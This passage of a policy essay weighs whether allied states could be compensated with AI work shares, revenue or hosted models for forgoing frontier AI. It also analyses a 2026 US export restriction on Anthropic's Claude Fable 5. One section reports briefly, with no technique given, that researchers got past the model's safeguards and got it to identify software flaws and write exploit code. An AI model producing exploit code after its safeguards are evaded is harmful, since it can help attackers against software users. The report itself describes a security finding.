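The largest item would buy about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and the data centers for them, at roughly $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. All five European gigafactories, at 100,000 chips each, would provide only a sixth as many chips. The political payments would include electricity subsidies and compensation for regions with data centers. Staff costs are high because the project would have to match American pay without offering valuable shares.

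Leicht calls the numbers guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude, and some of them are inconsistent. For example, the budget allows about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the stated pay of $5 million to $8 million a year, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. Correcting this would hardly change the total, which depends mainly on the number and price of chips.

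The money would have to come mostly from governments. If five governments paid equally, each would owe $100 billion, nearly five times what Italy expects to spend developing its new fighter. Leicht also estimated in June 2026 that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, raising the price to about $600 billion. The European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea have more to lose from a quarrel with Washington, and Leicht doubts that they would join reliably at first.

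The project would also need American chips, as would the one Abecassis and colleagues propose. Leicht expects Washington to consider blocking the sales, and suggests the members respond by threatening to withhold ASML's machines and other supplies that Nvidia depends on. But these supplies are also the allies' best leverage for securing access to American models, and a coalition that used them to protect its own project would have little left to trade. Leicht would start the project only if access deals failed and governments were willing to pay, and does not expect it to happen.

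## Whether work shares could compensate a state for forgoing frontier AI

An ally that leaves frontier AI to American companies can still use their models, much as the Netherlands flies a modern fighter it did not design. In the compensation test, V therefore covers only what a national model would provide beyond a foreign one. If access to foreign models is secure, this added value is a small part of AI's total value, though it could still exceed the value of any likely work share.

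### What a state loses and what it keeps

A state without a frontier developer forgoes the developer's profits and the taxes on them. So far the profits are small. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report in *Three theses on AI value capture* that Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and its first operating profit, of about $559 million. That is about 5 cents per dollar of revenue, and the company reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year.

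Garicano and Saa-Requejo think competition will keep AI developers' margins low, because business customers can switch developers easily and cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what the leaders can charge. They compare a popular Chinese model at $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is roughly a piece of a word) with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. They expect most of AI's value to go to the firms that use it and to the suppliers of chips and memory. One reader, who had co-written a plan for a European "CERN for AI", replied that Chinese open models were falling further behind. If that continues, the leading developers could charge more, and an ally that gave up frontier AI would forgo larger profits.

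The state may also get new models later than American users. In the interview with Reed, Leicht said that a lead of a few months matters little if a new product takes 24 months to reach production anyway. The lead could matter much more once AI also speeds up manufacturing, because the first companies to get each model could patent its discoveries and start on the next improvement sooner. But a national model removes the delay only if it is at the frontier, since a state whose own model is six months behind has the same delay as a customer that waits six months.

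Control is the hardest loss to value. A foreign government cannot withdraw a model that a state trains and runs itself, although it may be able to withhold the chips.

A state that forgoes developing frontier AI keeps most of the productivity gains, because these come from using AI. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that organizations' own procedures hold them back more than the quality of the models does. The United States spent $27 billion on digitizing hospital records from 2009, and more than a decade later physicians were still using about half their day to complete them. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimate national gains by multiplying how much AI improves a task by the share of tasks it can help with and the share of firms that use it. The developer's location does not affect this calculation, but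 they add that the gains require access to the most advanced models.

### A $1 trillion economy

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state with a $1 trillion economy receives $1 billion of AI work a year, or 0.1 percent of its output, for not building a frontier model. Suppose also that using AI adds one percentage point to annual growth for ten years. With no other growth, output in the tenth year would be 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105, times what it would have been without AI, a gain of roughly $105 billion that year.

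The state can get most of that gain with foreign models, so the work share has to make up only for the part that depends on having its own. The table shows what that loss would be in the tenth year, with all amounts in billions of dollars.

| Extra growth (points a year) | Total gain from AI | Loss if 1% depends on a national model | Loss if 5% does | Loss if 20% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
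| 0.8 | 83 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| 1.0 | 105 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 20.9 |
| 1.3 | 138 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 27.6 |
| 2.8 | 318 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 63.6 |

Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the service industries that AI helps most. These estimates may be too low because they are based on what language models could do in 2023, with some allowance for better software built around the models.

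In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 percent probability to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many tasks by 2030. In that case, they expected the American economy to grow 3.5 percent a year in the long run instead of 2.5 percent, which is the one-point difference in the example. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, AI experts expected 5.3 percent growth by 2050 in the same scenario, 2.8 points above the general forecast.

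The share of the gain that depends on a national model is much less certain. One way to estimate it is to assume that a state without one would receive each advance six months late. Its output in the tenth year would then be what it could otherwise have reached after nine and a half years. With one point of extra growth, output would be about $5.5 billion lower, a loss of 5 percent of the gain. The loss would be smaller if older models do most jobs nearly as well, and larger if early users' advantages compound, as Leicht fears.

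If a fifth of the $1 billion work share is net gain, the state gains $200 million a year, which covers only the smallest loss in the table. To cover a loss of $5.2 billion, it would need $26 billion of contracts a year. That is less than 4 percent of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026, so a work share that large is conceivable.

The state also saves the cost of its own program. If it would have paid a twentieth of Leicht's $500 billion estimate for an allied model, it saves $25 billion. Over the decade, one extra point of growth adds about $567 billion to output. Ignoring interest, the saving alone justifies staying out if no more than 4.4 percent of that gain depends on having a model. A total net gain of $2 billion from ten years of contracts would raise the limit to 4.8 percent. If the state would have had to keep paying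 for its program at the same rate for all ten years, the limits would be 11.0 percent without the contracts and 11.4 percent with them.

The work would therefore change the decision only within a range of 0.4 percentage points, and no government can estimate its dependence on a national model that precisely. A government that wants its own model for defense may assign V a value far above any in the table, in which case a work share of this size would not change its decision.

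### Splitting up the training

A firm can make an F-35 tail in one country, inspect it, and ship it to another for assembly, but training a model is harder to divide among countries. Thousands of chips adjust the same weights and exchange results after each step, so developers prefer to keep them close together on fast connections. Belfield warns that advances in distributed training, which lets distant sites train one model, would weaken the case for his whole scheme, which relies on a few large, visible data centers. Those advances would make the work easier to share, but they would also make it easier for an ally to train its own model unnoticed.

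Allies could still host data centers and do supporting work such as testing. Leicht expects that some treasuries would insist on having part of the investment at home even in an allied project. But a country that hosts a data center learns to build and power one, not to train a frontier model. Italy similarly gained mostly mechanical skills from assembling F-35s at Cameri.

### Income that allies already earn

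Many allied firms are doing well from AI even though their governments have not promised any restraint. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that AI demand is benefiting countries in the global technology supply chain. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips will take 60 percent of the 2026 output of N3, one of TSMC's advanced manufacturing processes, up from 9 percent in 2025. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply the memory, and the German company Zeiss makes optics for ASML's machines.

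American companies buy these things because they need them, so the allies would receive the revenue anyway, and it does not count toward G, the net gain from the promised work. Britain's offset from Boeing had the same weakness, because British firms would have won at least half of the work without it. To persuade an ally to forgo a frontier program, the United States would have to offer additional work and be able to withdraw it if the ally started one. It could credibly threaten to put a data center in another country, but it could not credibly threaten to stop using ASML's machines.

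The closest thing to a requirement that states forgo frontier AI is in a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. According to Brookings, the draft tells governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters reported the draft in August 2026 but could not determine whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organization, but the wording is broad enough to cover an AI model built jointly by allies. If Washington applied it that way, it would be demanding that allies forgo such a model in return for membership in a supply chain, without promising them any set amount of work.

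### Orders that may not last

F-35 suppliers can plan around a fleet of about 3,100 aircraft and decades of repairs. AI suppliers have no comparable order book, because developers replace their leading models within months and buy new generations of chips every year or two. Anthropic's expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 was more than double the $4.8 billion of the first, so an ally's orders could grow far beyond forecasts. They could also collapse if investors stop funding companies that are barely profitable. A work share set as a percentage of AI spending would grow with the industry but guarantee no minimum, while a fixed amount could soon become trivial compared with that spending.

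Automation threatens the skilled work most. Leicht said in June 2026 that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, already made up much of the talent base of frontier developers. Suppose $400 million of the $1 billion work share is for software and testing, and automation cuts what developers pay for it by 30 percent a year. After five years, that part would be worth about $67 million. The remaining $600 million, for equipment, power and buildings, is safer for now, but a finished data center employs few people. Leicht also expects the United States to have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and drop allied suppliers.

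### Sharing weights and methods

Copying a model's weights gives a thief the whole model, whereas stealing the design of one F-35 part leaves the thief far from having an aircraft. Belfield cites five levels of security for weights that RAND defined in 2024. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable states. No company had reached the third level at that time. Companies may have improved since then, but every additional site and partner gives a thief another opportunity.

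The Biden administration tried to manage this risk in January 2025 with a rule that allowed companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

Training methods are even harder to protect, because researchers who learn them can use them at home. Knowing the methods would also make it cheaper for an ally to build a national model later, much as technology from an arms offset can help a buyer build its own fighter. An American government that wants allies to forgo national models therefore has good reason to share finished models but not the methods, which would leave allies with the work from which they learn least.

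### Checking that nobody is building a model

Belfield proposes that governments register advanced chips, require developers to report large training runs in advance, and let auditors inspect data centers. In one technique, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, without needing to see what they are computing. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run. Belfield also estimated that by 2030 a frontier run could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, which would make the site hard to hide.

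The chips that run an American model can also train a rival one, so a large site does not prove that a state has a forbidden program. A state could also train a weaker model with far fewer chips. The two governments would have to agree on a limit on training and keep raising it as frontier models improve.

Several allies already have programs that such a limit might cover. According to Brookings, South Korea developed four models in the first half of 2026 that Epoch AI lists as notable, and Japan's Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips to develop models for robots and factories. Neither country is at the frontier, but both would lose something if an agreement restricted their work. Most allies have no comparable program and could not pay for a frontier model alone. A work share might be profitable for them, like the Dutch share of the F-35, but it would not be compensation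 for restraint.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

All these calculations assume that an ally can keep using American models, but the United States interrupted that access in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

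At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company cut off every customer's access to the two models but kept its other models available.

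The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

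Allies had no special protection. The European Union had been offered Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, and a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but that work gave Britain no claim to the finished model.

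At the G7 summit that week, leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France expected progress in the coming weeks. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But they were all American companies and agencies, and the exemption covered only Mythos 5.

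The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report security problems quickly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

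### What this means for assured access

The interruption lasted 19 days and affected models that were three days old, so the economic damage was probably small. A similar interruption would do much more damage in an economy that depended on AI. In the $1 trillion example, losing the whole gain for 19 days in the tenth year would cost about $5.4 billion, more than five years of the work share at its full contract value. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all foreign models stop and nothing replaces them.

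Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". The term fits AI better than the F-35, because a cutoff would weaken the jets only gradually, over months. Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and foreign users lost access to it within hours.

An access guarantee from Anthropic would not have prevented this, because the company had to obey the order regardless of its contracts. Export experts doubted that the order was lawful, since foreign users connect to a model remotely and nobody ships it abroad, but a lawsuit might have taken longer than the restriction lasted. A useful guarantee would have to come from the US government, which could exempt named allies from such orders or at least promise them advance notice and continued use of the models they already have. Britain's failure to get an exemption suggests that Washington would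 not readily give such a guarantee, and a later president could break it.

A guarantee is still a better thing to bargain for than contracts. If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, it is worth $105 billion a year to the state in the example by the tenth year. A guarantee that cut the chance of losing all of that for a year by one percentage point would be worth about $1 billion in that year, five times the net gain from the work.

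### A share of revenue or ownership

An ally could ask for a share of a developer's revenue instead of work for its firms. At the rate Anthropic expected in the second quarter of 2026, 1 percent of its revenue would be about $436 million a year. Almost all of that would be net gain, because the ally would not have to employ anyone or import materials to earn it. It would therefore be worth more than twice as much to the ally as $1 billion of contracts. Automation would not reduce it, and it would grow if AI became more valuable, which is when the ally would lose most by not having a developer.

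Shares in the company are riskier. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner. It put all its earnings from the scanner into staying ahead, and so needed a rescue by 1980. Frontier developers are also under pressure to spend what they earn on the next model. An ally that buys shares at the market price is simply investing. To be compensated, it would have to receive them free or at a discount, perhaps in return for cheap electricity and a data center site.

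It is hard to see why a developer would give up revenue to keep an ally out of a race it was unlikely to win. The US government has more reason to want the ally to stay out, but it would have to pay for the shares or force the company to issue them. Neither revenue nor shares would give the ally any control, and a shareholder would have lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else.

### Models hosted by the ally

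An ally could instead run its own copy of the model, an option in Belfield's plan, and would then lose only later improvements if it were cut off. If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, missing a year of improvements would cost the state in the example about $11 billion in the tenth year, while losing AI entirely that year would cost $105 billion. Hosting a copy would therefore prevent most of the damage from a cutoff, and it is the closest substitute for the control that a national model provides.

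For the same reason, the United States would be reluctant to agree. It restricted Fable 5 because of a weakness in its safeguards, and it could not easily correct such a weakness in a copy on foreign computers. It could attach legal conditions, including a duty to switch the copy off on request, but that would defeat the purpose for the ally. Brookings also notes that Noetra's Nvidia chips will remain exposed to American jurisdiction even in Japan. One compromise might be to host models a generation old, which are less dangerous if stolen and, if Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right, nearly as useful to most firms.

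Allies could also prepare a fallback without American permission. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that allies jointly fund an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. It would cost far less than competing with the leaders, limit what American companies could charge, and keep working during a cutoff. But it would be a poor fallback for cybersecurity, where being even slightly behind the attackers can be harmful. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada drew a similar lesson from the Fable 5 restriction, saying that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

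### Control of scarce inputs

Allies could also protect their access by threatening to withhold inputs such as ASML's machines and Korean memory chips. American companies would find these much harder to replace than the F-35 parts that Turkey made.

That leverage did not prevent the June restriction. Leicht thinks the administration never seriously considered the effect on allies, in which case the leverage could not have deterred it. If allies halted equipment deliveries, their own firms would lose sales immediately, but the supply of chips might take a year or more to fall because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own. The United States could also retaliate by restricting the American technology that some of this equipment contains. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use this leverage at all, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want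 to avoid.

A written agreement would make better use of the allies' position as suppliers. They could commit to supplying equipment and memory without interruption, and the United States could commit to keeping its models available to them on the same terms. Each side would then know in advance what it stood to lose. The agreement's weakness is that Washington could deal with the suppliers separately. Leicht expects Washington to use data centers and exemptions from export controls to tempt individual members away from any allied coalition, and a government that accepted would leave the others with less bargaining power.
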